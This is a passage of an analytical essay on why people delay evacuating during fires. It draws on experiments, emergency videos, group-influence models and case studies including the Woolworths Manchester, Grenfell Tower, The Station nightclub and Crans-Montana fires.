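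People can also influence each other before any alarm sounds. On 22 November 2006, Frantzich, Nilsson and colleagues used a staged car accident and fire to stop 29 uninformed participants in a road tunnel in Gothenburg. The alarm started two and a half minutes after the first car stopped, and several people had begun to leave by then. The researchers concluded that other people affected both the decision to leave and the choice of exit.

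### Videos of real emergencies

None of these experiments put anyone in danger. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* (van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) uses 126 public videos of 107 incidents, including fires, terrorist attacks, storms and alarms, to study what people do when they may be in danger.

The researchers classed a response as delayed if most of the people in view took 30 seconds or more to start leaving, or if something else held them up, such as congestion, collecting belongings, asking for information or waiting for another adult. People delayed in 44 of the videos, or 35%. Two people independently coded a fifth of the videos and agreed on 91% of the codes.

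The last column of the table gives the change in the odds of delay after allowing for the other factors, including recorded messages and live announcements. A number below 1 means delay was less likely.

| Factor | Delay when present | Delay when absent | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 49% | 28% | 1.89 (0.64 to 5.67) |
| Staff guiding people | 20% | 42% | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.90) |
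| Perceivable threat | 26% | 47% | 0.39 (0.15 to 1.02) |

Delay was more common in videos with an alarm, but the adjusted figure is compatible with alarms having no effect or shortening the delay. Alarms may often sound when there is nothing to see, which gives people less reason to hurry. This evidence is therefore too weak to support the paper's description of an alarm by itself as the least effective form of communication.

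The odds of delay were about a third as high when staff guided people as when they didn't. This is the clearest sign in the videos that other people's actions can get a crowd moving, but it is a correlation, and buildings with active staff may differ in other ways. The evidence is weaker if delay means only a slow start. In the 78 videos where the coders could time the start, people were slow in 28% of those with staff guidance and 45% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

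Van der Wal and colleagues did not record who followed whom, so the videos can't show directly how much ordinary bystanders influence each other. Their category of perceivable threat includes screaming and information from staff as well as visible flames, so it mixes the danger with other people's reactions to it. In 56% of the videos, somebody was absorbed in filming, which might suggest to others that there is no hurry. But most of the videos came from visitors, bystanders and evacuees, so the sample almost certainly exaggerates how common filming is.

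### Families and friends

People who know each other have another reason to wait. Sime, from Canter's group, found that people in a fire tend to move towards familiar people and places. Families and friends look for one another, wait until everyone is there, and leave together. Sime explained this by affiliation, the attachment that makes people in danger seek out those they are close to.

Affiliation, the wish to be with people we are close to, can delay people who are sure there is a fire and aren't afraid of looking foolish. A father who has seen the flames will still go back for his daughter. A clearer alarm may get him to start looking for her sooner, but he will still have to look.

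If a group waits for everyone, it leaves when its slowest member is ready. Suppose individual delays follow the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median of 2 minutes and a σ of 1, and the members get ready independently. The median delay is then 3.4 minutes for a couple and 5.4 minutes for a family of four. The real difference between groups and individuals is probably smaller, because family members hear the same alarm and help each other get ready. It would be larger if they first had to find each other.

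Attachment could also shorten the delay. If the first member to be ready always got the whole family out at once, the median delay for a family of four would fall to about 45 seconds. A family's speed therefore depends partly on whether it follows its quickest member or waits for its slowest.

*Measuring social influence and group formation during evacuation process* (2020) examined evacuations of a bus station, a sports centre and a library, and found that being within sight or earshot was important but did not alone determine who left with whom. Experiments that pair strangers may therefore underestimate how much families and friends affect each other.

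### Three people who influence each other

People in a group influence one another. *Binary Decision Process in Pre-Evacuation Behavior* (Wang, Luh and colleagues, 2025) models this by letting each person's intentions drift towards those of the people around them.

A simplified version with three people shows how a group can hold back the person most ready to leave. Suppose Alice's readiness to leave is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Ben's and Carol's are both 0.2. They talk until each person's readiness matches the group average, 0.43. If people leave only when their readiness reaches 0.5, nobody leaves, although Alice would have left if she had been alone. If Ben then smells smoke and his own readiness rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the average becomes 0.53 and all three leave, even though Carol has noticed nothing new.

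This assumes all three have equal influence. If Alice counted for half and the others for a quarter each, the average would start at 0.55, and they would all leave even if there were no smoke.

Wang and colleagues do not average readiness. In their model each person has an intended pre-evacuation time, and revises it at every step:

new time = (1 − p) × own time + p × weighted average of other people's times

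Here p measures how open the person is to influence, from 0 for someone who ignores everybody to 1 for someone who adopts the others' average. The weights can differ. A person leaves when the time since the alarm reaches their intended time.

In the paper's example, three people at first intend to leave after 5, 13 and 21 minutes, and converge on roughly 12.5. If the quickest person listens mainly to the slowest, they converge on about 14. If the quickest person is also more stubborn, they converge on about 10, but they take 11 minutes to agree, so the agreed time has already passed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in this position may leave separately or wait until they all agree.

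The same influence can also speed people up. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carol plan to leave after 5, 13 and 21 minutes. Once a minute, anyone open to influence shifts their planned leaving time halfway towards the average of the other two. The table compares three cases.

| | Alice leaves | Ben leaves | Carol leaves | Leave within 10 minutes | Leave within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody influences anybody | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 person | 2 people |
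| All three are open to influence | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | Nobody | 3 people |
| Alice ignores the others | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 people | 3 people |

When all three are open to influence, Carol leaves eight minutes earlier than she would have alone and Alice leaves eight minutes later. This saves Carol if they have 15 minutes to get out, but kills Alice if they have only 10. If Alice sticks to her own judgement and Ben and Carol stay as open to influence as before, they follow her out two minutes later.

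This broadly matches what happened in the real laboratory room, where people mostly did whatever their companion did. But Wang and colleagues have demonstrated their model only in simulations, and call for data to test it and set its parameters. The model is hard to test because nobody can observe when a person in a group would have left if they had been alone. Researchers would have to assign people at random to be alone or in company, as Kinateder and Warren did, and compare how long they took to leave.

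## Waiting for staff and following instructions

In the laboratory, a companion could keep most participants in the room despite knowing no more than they did. Staff usually have more influence than a companion, because people expect whoever runs a building to know whether there is a fire. People also tend to keep to the role they had before the alarm, with diners eating and clerks typing until somebody in charge tells them to stop.

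### Keeping to a role

*Resident Decision-Making*, a review by Gwynne, Templeton and Spearpoint for the British government, concludes that people in an emergency keep their existing roles for as long as those seem adequate to deal with the problem. Strangers find it hard to change what other people do unless the strangers seem to have expertise or authority.

Canter found that roles shaped what people did in each kind of building he studied. In homes, men were more likely to fight the fire, and women were more likely to warn others and then wait for instructions. In hospitals, news of a fire usually went first to senior nurses, who investigated and decided where to take the patients. Junior nurses followed their orders, but interviews suggested that they often got the information they needed late.

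Customers in a restaurant order, eat and pay, and rarely break off in the middle. Canter thinks delay is more likely during an activity like this, which has a fixed sequence and a clear end. But diners may also stay simply because they assume the smoke comes from cooking, as it usually does in a restaurant. Learning that there is a fire should make those diners leave, but it may not be enough for someone who is keeping to their role as a customer.

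Canter quotes an example of the second kind from the 1960 fire at Henderson's, a Liverpool department store. A waitress told a customer in the restaurant that the place was on fire and asked her to leave quickly. The customer banged her stick on the floor, demanded to see the manager, and still would not go when thicker smoke came in. She may not have believed the waitress, but she evidently thought the manager should settle the matter. In the same restaurant, a supervisor told a cashier to empty her till and get out while customers were still queuing to pay.

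Ordinary rules can also keep people away from the best exit. Canter describes a nursing-home fire in which 16 of the 22 people surveyed afterwards had left by the central staircase, towards the fire, although some had emergency exits within feet of their rooms. Staff had told people to leave, which usually meant taking the central stairs, and residents saw others going that way. On a normal day, anyone who used another staircase set off an alarm and got a severe reprimand. Gwynne and colleagues recommend telling residents in advance that nobody will blame them for breaking such rules once an alarm sounds.

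### The Woolworths fire in Manchester

The best-known story about role-keeping comes from the Woolworths store in Piccadilly, Manchester, where a fire on 8 May 1979 killed nine customers and an employee. The second floor contained the furniture department and a 208-seat self-service restaurant. Foster, who investigated the fire for the store's insurers, describes how it spread in *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979*.

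At 1.25pm a contractor on a ladder saw flames behind a row of wardrobes, which screened off a store of foam-filled furniture. Moments later the flames reached the ceiling, and the fire spread through the stored furniture. Within about two minutes, a layer of smoke roughly two metres deep covered the whole floor, including the restaurant. By then, staff and customers had begun to evacuate the restaurant. The nine customers who died had been in the restaurant and collapsed very close to one of the escape staircases.

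Later tests confirm how little time there was. *Sprinklers for Life Safety in Department Stores* (Harwood and Hume, 1992) describes fires fuelled by two chairs and two settees in a full-scale copy of a sales floor. Without sprinklers, the smoke passed the researchers' danger limit between three and four minutes after ignition. The Manchester fire had much more furniture to burn, and it had been burning for an unknown time when the contractor saw it.

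The official account is the Home Office's *Report of the Planning/Legislation Sub-Committee on the Fire at Woolworth's, Piccadilly, Manchester*. The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament in May 1980 that he accepted its recommendations and saw no purpose in a further inquiry (Hansard, 1980). He singled out the recommendation to regulate how shops displayed foam-filled furniture.

The inquiries into the 1979 Manchester Woolworth fire found that the alarm did not sound in the staff areas and that, because of a mix-up, the staff did not call the fire brigade (*Carelessness, complacency ... catastrophe*, part of the Woolworths Museum's online history of the company). A taxi firm's radio operator made the first call at around 1.30pm, after one of the drivers saw smoke (BBC News, *What happened in the 1979 Manchester Woolworth fire?*).

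Canter quotes a relief telephone operator at the store who may have been part of the mix-up. A man came in, shouted something and went out again. She thought he had said there was a fight on the second floor, so she went on answering the phone. Colleagues would expect the operator to call the fire brigade, but she didn't because she had misheard one word.

Neither Foster nor the museum says when the alarm sounded, so we cannot calculate how long the diners took to respond. Foster's account does show that the evacuation started within a few minutes of the discovery, which would be a good response in most fires.

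### Did diners stay to finish their meals?

In a popular version of the story, customers in the restaurant refused to leave because they had paid for their food, and some kept queueing at an abandoned till. Little of this can be traced to a witness in Manchester.

Canter's chapter describes both the queue at the till and the diner who would not leave, but they come from the Liverpool fire of 1960. The chapter lists quotations from the two stores side by side, so a reader could easily mix them up. The Woolworths Museum tells of an elderly woman who insisted on finishing a pot of tea she had paid for, but that was in the company's Colchester store in 1973, where nobody was hurt. The nearest thing to a Manchester source is a woman quoted by Mancunian Matters, a local news site, who remembered reading in the paper about a man who wanted to go on eating and had to be dragged out.

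Canter does quote a diner in Manchester who stayed, but for a different reason. She was having lunch with her mother when she saw smoke and a small flame, which seemed to come from the kitchen. She thought it was the chip pan and carried on chatting. Another shopper, having lunch with her brother, looked up, saw the smoke and shouted "fire".

Canter also counted what people at Woolworths did before they decided to leave. Of 75 actions in the witness statements, he classed 51, or 68%, as effective, such as warning others or fetching an extinguisher. In the three other public buildings he compared, including the Beverly Hills Supper Club, the share was between 48% and 54%. Of the 24 ineffective actions at Woolworths, 11 were ignoring the signs or delaying. The count covers staff as well as customers, so it can't show how the diners behaved. It also leaves out whatever the people who died did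 before they tried to leave. Even so, it gives no reason to think people at Woolworths were unusually stubborn.

Where the nine customers died is also evidence against the popular account. They had left their tables and almost reached the stairs. BBC News reports that most of the dead had been in the restaurant and could not find the exits through the smoke. Some of them may have left late, and a minute's delay could have been fatal, whether they spent it finishing a cup of tea, wondering about the chip pan or waiting for someone to give an order. A few diners may well have stayed for their food, but the available evidence does not support the claim that this is why people died.

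### When everyone waits for an order

People who rely on staff can leave quickly once staff tell them to. Canter found that people often evacuated quickly when they got appropriate information. When a former employee threw petrol bombs into a home for elderly people at 3.15 a.m., nobody died, which Canter credits to the nurses' teamwork and single chain of command. In the nursing-home fire that killed 21 people, staff had no clear chain of command and delayed part of the evacuation while they discussed what to do. This may not explain the difference in deaths, because Canter thinks the most direct cause of the 21 deaths was a door that had become too hot to shut.

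Relying on staff shortens each person's hesitation, but everyone has to wait while staff find out about the fire, agree on what to do and pass on the order. In the earlier example, people had to start leaving within 3 minutes, and 34% were too late when they decided for themselves. The table compares this with people who wait for an order and obey it within half a minute.

| Who decides | When the order comes | Share who start too late |
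|---|---|---|
| Each person | No order | 34% |
| Staff, for everybody | After 2 minutes | 0% |
| Staff, for everybody | After 4 minutes | 100% |
| Staff for half the people, the rest for themselves | After 4 minutes | 67% |

Waiting for staff is therefore the best policy if the order comes after 2 minutes and the worst if it comes after 4. Staff could easily spend those two extra minutes telephoning a manager who wants to see the fire himself.

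In large disasters, the order to leave has often come late. Sime (1992), in *Human Behaviour in Fires*, timed the evacuation of a lecture theatre and found that people spent two-thirds of the time between the alarm and their exit not moving. He argued that this share had normally been much larger in major fires, measured from the discovery of the fire, because staff were slow to warn the public and alarms were poor.

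*Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* (Sime, 1999) reviewed six disasters, including the Woolworths and King's Cross underground fires, and linked the delay in warning the public to mistaken beliefs about panic. If managers hold back a warning because they fear a stampede, people may have so little time left that they have to run, which looks like the panic the managers were trying to prevent. An experiment in a Newcastle underground station showed that staff can get a crowd moving quickly. However, staff can do this only after somebody has told them to.

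### The Cook County fire: an order to leave

When fire broke out in the Cook County Administration Building in Chicago on 17 October 2003, people inside got a clear order within minutes. The 36-storey office building had almost no sprinklers, and six people died. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reconstructs the evacuation from security records, lobby video and a survey. The survey drew 551 responses, 89 of them from the about 250 people who were in the building when the order came.

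| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:57 p.m. | An employee smells smoke on the 12th floor |
| 5:02:29 | A security officer calls the emergency services |
| 5:03:15 | The first announcement tells people to evacuate the 12th floor |
| 5:05:05 | Announcements tell everyone to leave by the stairs and not use the lifts |
| 5:06:29 | Firefighters arrive |
| 6:39:30 | The fire department reports that the fire is out |

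The building's plan was to move people from only eight floors: the fire floor, the two above it and the five below. Everyone else was to stay where they were. But when the building engineer unlocked the office where the fire was, a backdraft (a burst of flame when air reaches a fire starved of oxygen) knocked him down. From the smoke-filled corridor, he radioed the security desk to evacuate the 12th floor, then the eight floors in the plan, and almost immediately afterwards the whole building.

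More people followed the order when it was clearer. Of the 36 respondents who first heard that the 12th floor should evacuate, only eight started to leave, and the rest talked it over or got ready. Those whose first message was to evacuate the whole building were quick to put away their papers, pick up their belongings and leave. Of the 22 people who heard a second message, 20 then started to leave. The other two heard only another order for the 12th floor and went on working. Some of this difference may be because more people had smelled smoke by the time of the later messages. It was also the start of the weekend, and many people wanted to go home anyway. Respondents estimated that they started to leave an average of five minutes after noticing something was wrong.

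The building had two staircases, and conditions in both seemed acceptable at first, with the lights on and at most light smoke. The firefighters had chosen to attack the fire from the southeast staircase. They connected their hoses there and got as far as the door to the 12th floor, where heat and smoke stopped them. People coming down from above met heavier smoke, and then firefighters who told them to go back up.

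They could not get out of the staircase on the floors above, because its doors locked behind anyone who entered. One man tried every door on his way up until he found an unlocked one on the 27th floor. The fire was on the 12th. He wedged the door open and shouted down to the others. Some of them reached it and crossed to the northwest staircase. Others could not climb any further and lay down to breathe the cleaner air at the cracks of the doors. Firefighters later found six people dead near the 20th to 24th floors.

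Training had not prepared people for this. Although 85% of respondents had taken part in a drill, only about 20% understood the official plan, and 48% did not know that the doors would lock. In drills, a security officer held open a door on a lower floor. On the day of the fire, no security supervisor was on duty, and the key was in an office on the third floor.

An order to leave was right for people near the fire, but probably wrong for many on the upper floors. Only 44% of respondents from above the 21st floor smelled smoke before they left their floor, and under the official plan they would have stayed there. Sending them down the northwest staircase would also have kept them away from the hoses. But the security staff kept broadcasting much the same message every 15 seconds for two hours. Proulx and Reid found that nobody had set up a system to pass new information between the firefighters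 and the people making the announcements. As in the South Tower, listeners could not tell how little the announcer knew.

About half of the respondents disobeyed part of the order by trying to take a lift. Those who used a lift took an average of 5.8 minutes to get out, while those who used the stairs took 15.1. Proulx and Reid think that the lifts may have saved lives. The survey probably overstates how many people used them, because the lobby cameras recorded 223 people leaving after 5:05 and only 59 of them came out of a lift. The survey also excludes the people who died on the stairs. Lifts can fail or open onto a burning floor, so one fire in which they kept running does not show that people should generally ignore the warning against using them.

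### Grenfell Tower: an order to stay

Residents of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, had the opposite instruction. If a fire broke out in somebody else's flat, they were to stay in their own unless heat or smoke reached them. This advice, known as "stay put", relies on walls, floors and doors to contain a fire in the flat where it starts. As long as they do, people in other flats are usually safer at home than on a smoky staircase, and firefighters can use the stairs without residents in the way. Grenfell had only one staircase, and no alarm that could signal an evacuation of the whole building.

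The fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen on 14 June 2017, and a resident called the fire brigade at 00:54. Flames spread through the window area to the combustible cladding on the outside of the tower and reached the roof before 01:30. Seventy-two people died.

Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry published its first report in October 2019. It concluded that the fire brigade could and should have decided to evacuate the tower between 01:30 and 01:50, and that doing so would probably have saved lives. By then it was clear that the fire was out of control and the building was no longer containing it. Control-room staff did not start telling all callers to leave until about 02:35, and the commander at the tower withdrew the advice to stay put at 02:47. The first of these changes came about 45 minutes after 01:50, the latest time the inquiry gave for deciding to evacuate.

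The smoke in the stairs got much worse during those 45 minutes. According to the inquiry, the stairs held less smoke until around 01:50, and 168 people had escaped by then, although the official advice was still to stay. The stairs then began to fill, and by 02:20 the smoke was a risk to life, though some people still got through. If the order to leave had come at 01:40, most people could probably have used the stairs. An hour later, people given that order had to walk through toxic smoke, often after someone on the telephone had told them to wait for rescue.

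An evacuation at 01:40 would still have been dangerous. Firefighters would have had to spread the order by telephone and by knocking on doors, and residents coming down would have met crews going up. So the inquiry's claim that fewer people would have died is more convincing than any estimate of the number of lives saved.

The inquiry attributed the delay largely to poor preparation. Commanders had not been trained to recognise when a tower needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation, and the brigade had no plan for evacuating Grenfell. The officers at the scene could not conceive that the whole building might fail to contain a fire. Control-room staff were advising callers without reliable information from the tower about where the fire had spread. Residents who could see flames at the window sometimes knew more about their own danger than the person advising them.

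### When one mistake affects everyone

Central control also changes how mistakes are spread among people. Suppose a building has 200 residents, each with a 1 in 5 chance of making the wrong choice about whether to leave. If they judge independently, about 40 will be wrong in a typical fire, and hardly ever more than 60. If they all follow a commander who is wrong in 1 fire in 20, the average falls to 10 per fire, but whenever the commander is wrong, all 200 residents are wrong at once.

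Neighbours influence each other, so their mistakes would not be independent, and the contrast would be smaller. It is still large enough to explain how an instruction can work well in many small fires and then contribute to a disaster. A long run of successes also gives commanders little practice in noticing when the instruction no longer fits.

One safeguard is to tell people beforehand which signs override the instruction. Gwynne and colleagues point out that residents won't know by default when a fire is out of control or has defeated the building's protection, and they recommend guidance on what to look for. Smoke coming into the flat is an obvious sign, and flames climbing the outside of the building could be another. The signs have to be specific. If the rule were to leave at the first smell of smoke, people would go onto the stairs during ordinary kitchen fires, when they would have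 been safe in their flats.

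## Nightclub fires, where flames come before the alarm

Most residents of Grenfell Tower had to judge a fire in somebody else's flat. At a concert, hundreds of people may be looking at the place where a fire starts, so they have much less reason to doubt the fire is real. They may also have much less time to escape.

### The Station, second by second

On 20 February 2003, a band set off fireworks on stage at The Station, a crowded single-storey nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. The fireworks lit foam that lined the walls and ceiling around the stage, and the fire killed 100 people.

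A television cameraman was filming in the club that night. In *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire*, Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues (2005) used his footage to time most of the events below to within about two seconds. A criminal investigation took priority over their work for NIST and its partners, so they could interview few witnesses and obtained nothing from the burned building.

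| Time after the foam caught fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Flames appear on the wall to the left of the stage |
| 0:11 | Band members notice the fire |
| 0:18 | The cameraman heads for the front door |
| 0:24 | The first people in the audience visibly recognise the danger |
| 0:30 | The band stops playing, and most of the crowd starts to leave |
| 0:36 | The first callers reach the emergency services |
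| 0:41 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 1:11 | The cameraman gets out in a steady stream of people |
| 1:26 | Flames are visible inside the exit beside the stage |
| About 1:30 | People block the front door, and others break windows to get out |
| 1:42 | The camera shows people piled up in the front doorway |
| 4:08 | The last recorded escape through a window of the main bar |
| 5:21 | A fire engine is at the scene |

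The alarm sounded about 11 seconds after most of the crowd had started to leave, so it had little to do with their decision. They responded to the flames about as quickly as shoppers responded in the British drills. Grosshandler and colleagues noted that many people did not move when they first saw the flames, but judged that the delay would not be considered excessive in an ordinary fire.

A few seconds could still decide whether someone got out. The cameraman, who was three to six rows from the stage, started to leave at 18 seconds and reached the open air 53 seconds later. A man in the audience who was nearer the door turned to leave at 29 seconds and got out about 40 seconds later. If the cameraman had also waited until 29 seconds, he would have reached the doorway at 1:22 at the earliest. He might then have been trapped, because the crush formed sometime between 1:11, when a gap appeared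 behind the people coming out, and about 1:30.

### What the audience thought they were seeing

*The Station Nightclub Fire* (Fahy, 2013) presents an analysis by Fahy, Guylène Proulx and Jennifer Flynn of witness statements covering 355 people who had been in the club. At least 455 people were there and 100 died, so the 355 are nearly all of the survivors.

Nearly everyone noticed the fire, but many misjudged how serious it was. Of the 277 people who said how they became aware of it, 90% noticed it immediately and another 5% noticed other people reacting. Of the 191 people who described how serious it had seemed, 54% said it had looked serious. Another 42% had thought that it was part of the performance, that it would go out, that somebody would put it out, or that it wasn't too bad. The rest had watched to see what would happen or felt mesmerised. Of those who thought it was serious, 56%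 decided to leave immediately, or about three in ten of the 191.

The harmless explanation was a reasonable guess for the first few seconds, because the band had just set off a fountain of sparks on purpose. Staff apparently did not tell anyone to leave. Christopher Travis, who was in the middle of the crowd, said nobody wanted to give up their spot and people felt the fire would just be put out. He did not start to leave until the lights had failed.

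Nearly all the statements come from survivors, so these percentages probably understate how many people misjudged the fire. Investigators collected the statements for criminal and civil cases, and 164 of the 355 do not record how serious the fire seemed.

People at The Station did much less before leaving than World Trade Center survivors had. Very few customers gathered belongings, although a bartender took the cash register and the tip jar, and a server hid a tray of drinks in the kitchen. Of 153 people who had come with others, 124 were already beside their companions, and only 13 tried to find anyone. Eight people tried to fight the fire. Most of the delay therefore came from deciding what the flames meant.

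### The crush at the front door

The main entrance had double doors, but people had to pass through a single inner door to reach them. Between 56% and 66% of the people in the club seem to have tried to leave that way. Of the 82 customers whose statements mentioned exits, 24 knew only of the main entrance.

The exit beside the stage was the closest for many people, but fire and smoke made it impassable within about 85 seconds. Thirteen witnesses also said a bouncer had blocked the way to it. A club employee told one customer, Walter Castle, that the exit was for the band only, and Castle threw him aside. The employee seems to have been keeping to his ordinary role, like the staff and customers described in the previous section.

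Where people were standing when the fire started strongly affected how they got out. The table shows the routes survivors took from four parts of the club, based on Fahy's figures.

| Position when the fire started | Front door | Bar door | Window | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the stage or on the dance floor (75 people) | 16 | 4 | 45 | 10 |
| Behind the dance floor (74 people) | 40 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
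| Main bar (37 people) | 8 | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Entryway (17 people) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the survivors from behind the dance floor used the front door, compared with about a fifth of those from nearer the stage. Most of the second group escaped through windows. A further 62 survivors tried the front door, failed and found another way out.

Nobody knows exactly what started the crush. NIST's *Key Findings and Recommendations for Improvement* attributes it to streams of people merging at the single inner door while conditions behind them quickly worsened. One man told the *Providence Journal* that he was almost outside when he tripped over somebody lying across the doorway, and the people behind fell on top of him.

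Some survivors described a stampede or panic, but Grosshandler and colleagues found no evidence of panic in the video. People pushed hard, with good reason, because the smoke was behind them. Many also helped each other. According to Fahy, 41 people pulled or tried to pull others from the front door or windows, and six went back inside.

Rescuers found 96 bodies at the scene, 58 of them in or near the main entryway or in the sunroom beside it. Another 23 were in the dart room, storage area and office, perhaps because people had lost their way in the smoke. These positions suggest that most of the dead had tried to get out, but they don't show when each person started.

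### Slow response or too little time

People may still be inside a building when it becomes deadly because they started leaving late or because they had too little time to get out. For the fire at The Station, we can roughly estimate how much each contributed.

NIST rebuilt the stage area in a laboratory and set fire to similar foam. Conditions at head height in the middle of the room became lethal in less than 90 seconds. The researchers also simulated the evacuation of 420 people, about the number the 2003 model codes would have allowed. The simulation assumed that everybody started to leave immediately, that no smoke slowed them down, and that every exit stayed open. Emptying the building still took 188 to 202 seconds, so the required safe egress time was more than twice the available time, even with no pre-evacuation time.

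The next table shows how many people were still inside after 90 seconds in three versions of the simulation.

| Simulated evacuation, with no delay | Still inside after 90 seconds |
|---|---|
| Every exit stays open | 208 |
| Fire blocks the stage exit after 30 seconds | 271 |
| Fire blocks the stage exit after 30 seconds, but the front entrance has no narrow inner door | 201 |

A second computer program gave somewhat lower figures, of 166 for the first version and 173 for the third.

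In the second version, which is the closest to the real building, 149 people got out in 90 seconds, or about 1.7 a second. At that rate, if the crowd had stood still for the first 30 seconds, about 50 fewer people would have got out, leaving roughly 320 inside. If everyone had set off at 11 seconds, when the band noticed the fire, about 290 would have been left. These estimates are rough because people do not leave at a constant rate, and a crowd that started after 30 seconds would also have lost the stage exit.

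By this calculation, the delay did about as much harm as the narrow inner door or the loss of the stage exit. It probably contributed to some of the deaths, but even if everyone had started to leave immediately, 271 people would still have been inside when much of the club became lethal.

The figures do not predict deaths. The real club held more people than the simulation, yet 100 died, partly because the main bar stayed survivable for longer. The simulations also excluded escape through windows, which is how 99 of the survivors in Fahy's analysis got out.

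Slowing the fire would have helped most. The Station had no sprinklers, but when NIST repeated the laboratory fire with them, conditions at head height stayed survivable for the whole test, which lasted more than five minutes. That would have been enough time for the 202-second evacuation and a 30-second delay, with more than a minute left over.

Starting sooner still helped any one person a lot, because it gave them a better place in the queue. If everyone had started 10 seconds earlier, the crowd as a whole would have gained less, because the same people would have competed for the same door and only those who got through in the extra 10 seconds would have benefited. Survivors can therefore be right that reacting quickly saved them, even though some people would still have died if everyone had reacted quickly.

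### A busboy's announcement at the Beverly Hills Supper Club

An NFPA (2006) case study of nightclub fires names combustible interior finishes, overcrowding and problems with exits as factors common to the Station nightclub fire and several earlier disasters. One was the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, which killed 165 people on 28 May 1977. Most guests could not see that fire when it began, so somebody had to tell them about it.

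There may have been signs of the fire half an hour earlier. FireRescue1 reports that a wedding party left the Zebra Room at about 8:30 p.m. because of excessive heat and loud noises. The room stood empty until 8:59, when an employee smelled smoke and confirmed it was there. If the heat came from the fire, people took about 60 times as long to recognise the fire as the crowd at The Station took to start leaving.

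Between 900 and 1,300 people were waiting in the Cabaret Room to see the singer John Davidson. Accounts of the room's safe capacity vary from 600 to 900, but all describe the room as overcrowded. Walter Bailey, an 18-year-old busboy, wanted to warn the audience. According to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, his superiors were reluctant, so he went ahead without them, although he was not certain the fire would spread.

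At about 9 p.m. Bailey interrupted the two comedians on stage, announced that there was a fire in the building and pointed out the exits (WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station). Some people did not take him seriously. One witness, Norma Lou Mitchell, said he had seemed like part of the act (quoted in Dayton Daily News, *On this date*). Jim McDonald, one of the comedians, recalled that people streamed out while he and his partner repeated the directions and told jokes to keep everyone calm.

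Even if all 165 people who died were in the Cabaret Room, at least 735 of its 900 or more occupants survived, or over 80%. It is harder to say how many survived because of Bailey, since neither WVXU nor the Dayton Daily News says when smoke reached the room. McDonald said smoke was billowing everywhere by the time almost everybody had left, so Bailey probably gave hundreds of people a useful head start. But some people did not have enough time, and the Dayton Daily News describes bodies at blocked entrances.

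The audience had little reason to act without Bailey. QRFS's *The Deadliest Fires in US History*, a blog post by a fire equipment seller, reports that the club had no emergency notification system and that employees had to spread the news in person. Bailey was a junior employee, and diners in the Liverpool department store had not obeyed a waitress with a similar message. But he had a microphone and the whole room's attention, and the comedians backed him up. Some people mistook his warning for a joke, much as people at The Station thought the flames were part of the show.

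### Crans-Montana: what is known so far

At 1:26 a.m. on 1 January 2026, fire broke out at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana. It killed 41 people and injured 115. Beatrice Pilloud, the chief prosecutor of the canton of Valais, said the evidence pointed to lit sparklers on champagne bottles held too close to the basement ceiling. The authorities think a flashover probably followed, in which nearly everything flammable in a room ignites almost at once. Most of the dead were in the basement, according to the Greek Newsbeast report *Τι είναι το φαινόμενο «flashover» που καταδίκασε σε σχεδόν ακαριαίο θάνατο*.

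Investigators have not yet established the cause or how the foam in the basement burned. They had expected an expert report on both in August 2026, but it will now arrive at the end of January 2027 at the earliest (La Télé's *Report de la restitution du rapport d'expertise sur Crans-Montana* (2026)). Without an official timeline, we cannot compare how quickly people reacted with how long they had.

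Accounts of the exits conflict. Stéphane Ganzer, the canton's head of security, said there was an emergency exit but that most people had not noticed it because of the sudden fire and smoke. Jacques Moretti, who ran the bar with his wife Jessica, told investigators there were two exits with at least four signs between them. *Investigation files contain serious accusations from bar patrons* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that several guests told the police they had seen no emergency exits or signs in the basement. People can easily miss a sign in thick smoke, so the guests' statements do not prove there were no signs.

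Moretti also said that a service door at the back of the basement, normally open, was locked that night, and that he could not explain why. He and others broke it open, and witnesses reported finding several people behind it in critical condition (blue News' *Investigation files on Crans-Montana raise new questions*). If the investigation confirms this, anyone who chose that door was trapped, however quickly they had reacted. People outside opened other routes. Nestor Fischer, aged 17, and two others broke a glass door and used their phone lights to guide people to it.

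Moretti told the police that the staff had not been trained for emergencies. Neither Ziegler nor blue News reports whether a fire alarm sounded, so there is no basis yet for claiming that people at Crans-Montana ignored one.

Videos from the bar led to a different accusation, that young people had stood filming the fire instead of escaping. One social-media post, which the Greek news site Enikos reproduced, claimed that survival instincts seemed to fade and that alcohol might have made this worse. This was the poster's opinion, and no investigator is known to have reached the same conclusion. Another clip, from the start of the fire, reportedly shows young people trying to put it out.

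Short clips are poor evidence that people failed to act. They do not show what the person holding the phone did next, and people who left without filming made no clips. The cameraman at The Station kept filming as he escaped, and he set off before almost anyone else. Someone who stops to film may lose vital seconds, but investigators would need to time the footage against the fire to find out whether that happened at Crans-Montana.

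The claim about alcohol is equally hard to assess. Kinkel and colleagues found little research on how intoxication affects people's behaviour in fires. At The Station, 56 survivors mentioned drinking, but only two described themselves as intoxicated.

WhatsApp messages from 2019 are more direct evidence of an early warning. They suggest that the Morettis knew sparklers could set the bar alight, according to Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026). No court has tested that reading of the messages, and the couple are presumed innocent. If it is correct, they had years to act on a danger that their guests may have had only seconds to respond to.

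### Did people ignore the danger?

A person can ignore a danger only if they recognise it and have time to act. Many people at The Station did not recognise the danger at first, and many who did could not reach an exit in time. The claim that people ignored the danger best fits those who thought the fire was serious but did not immediately decide to leave, though some of them may have spent that time warning others or fetching an extinguisher.

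The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who can see flames may still assume somebody has them under control. This assumption is especially easy to make at a show, where fire can be part of the entertainment and the performers may keep playing. At The Station, most people held it for less than half a minute.

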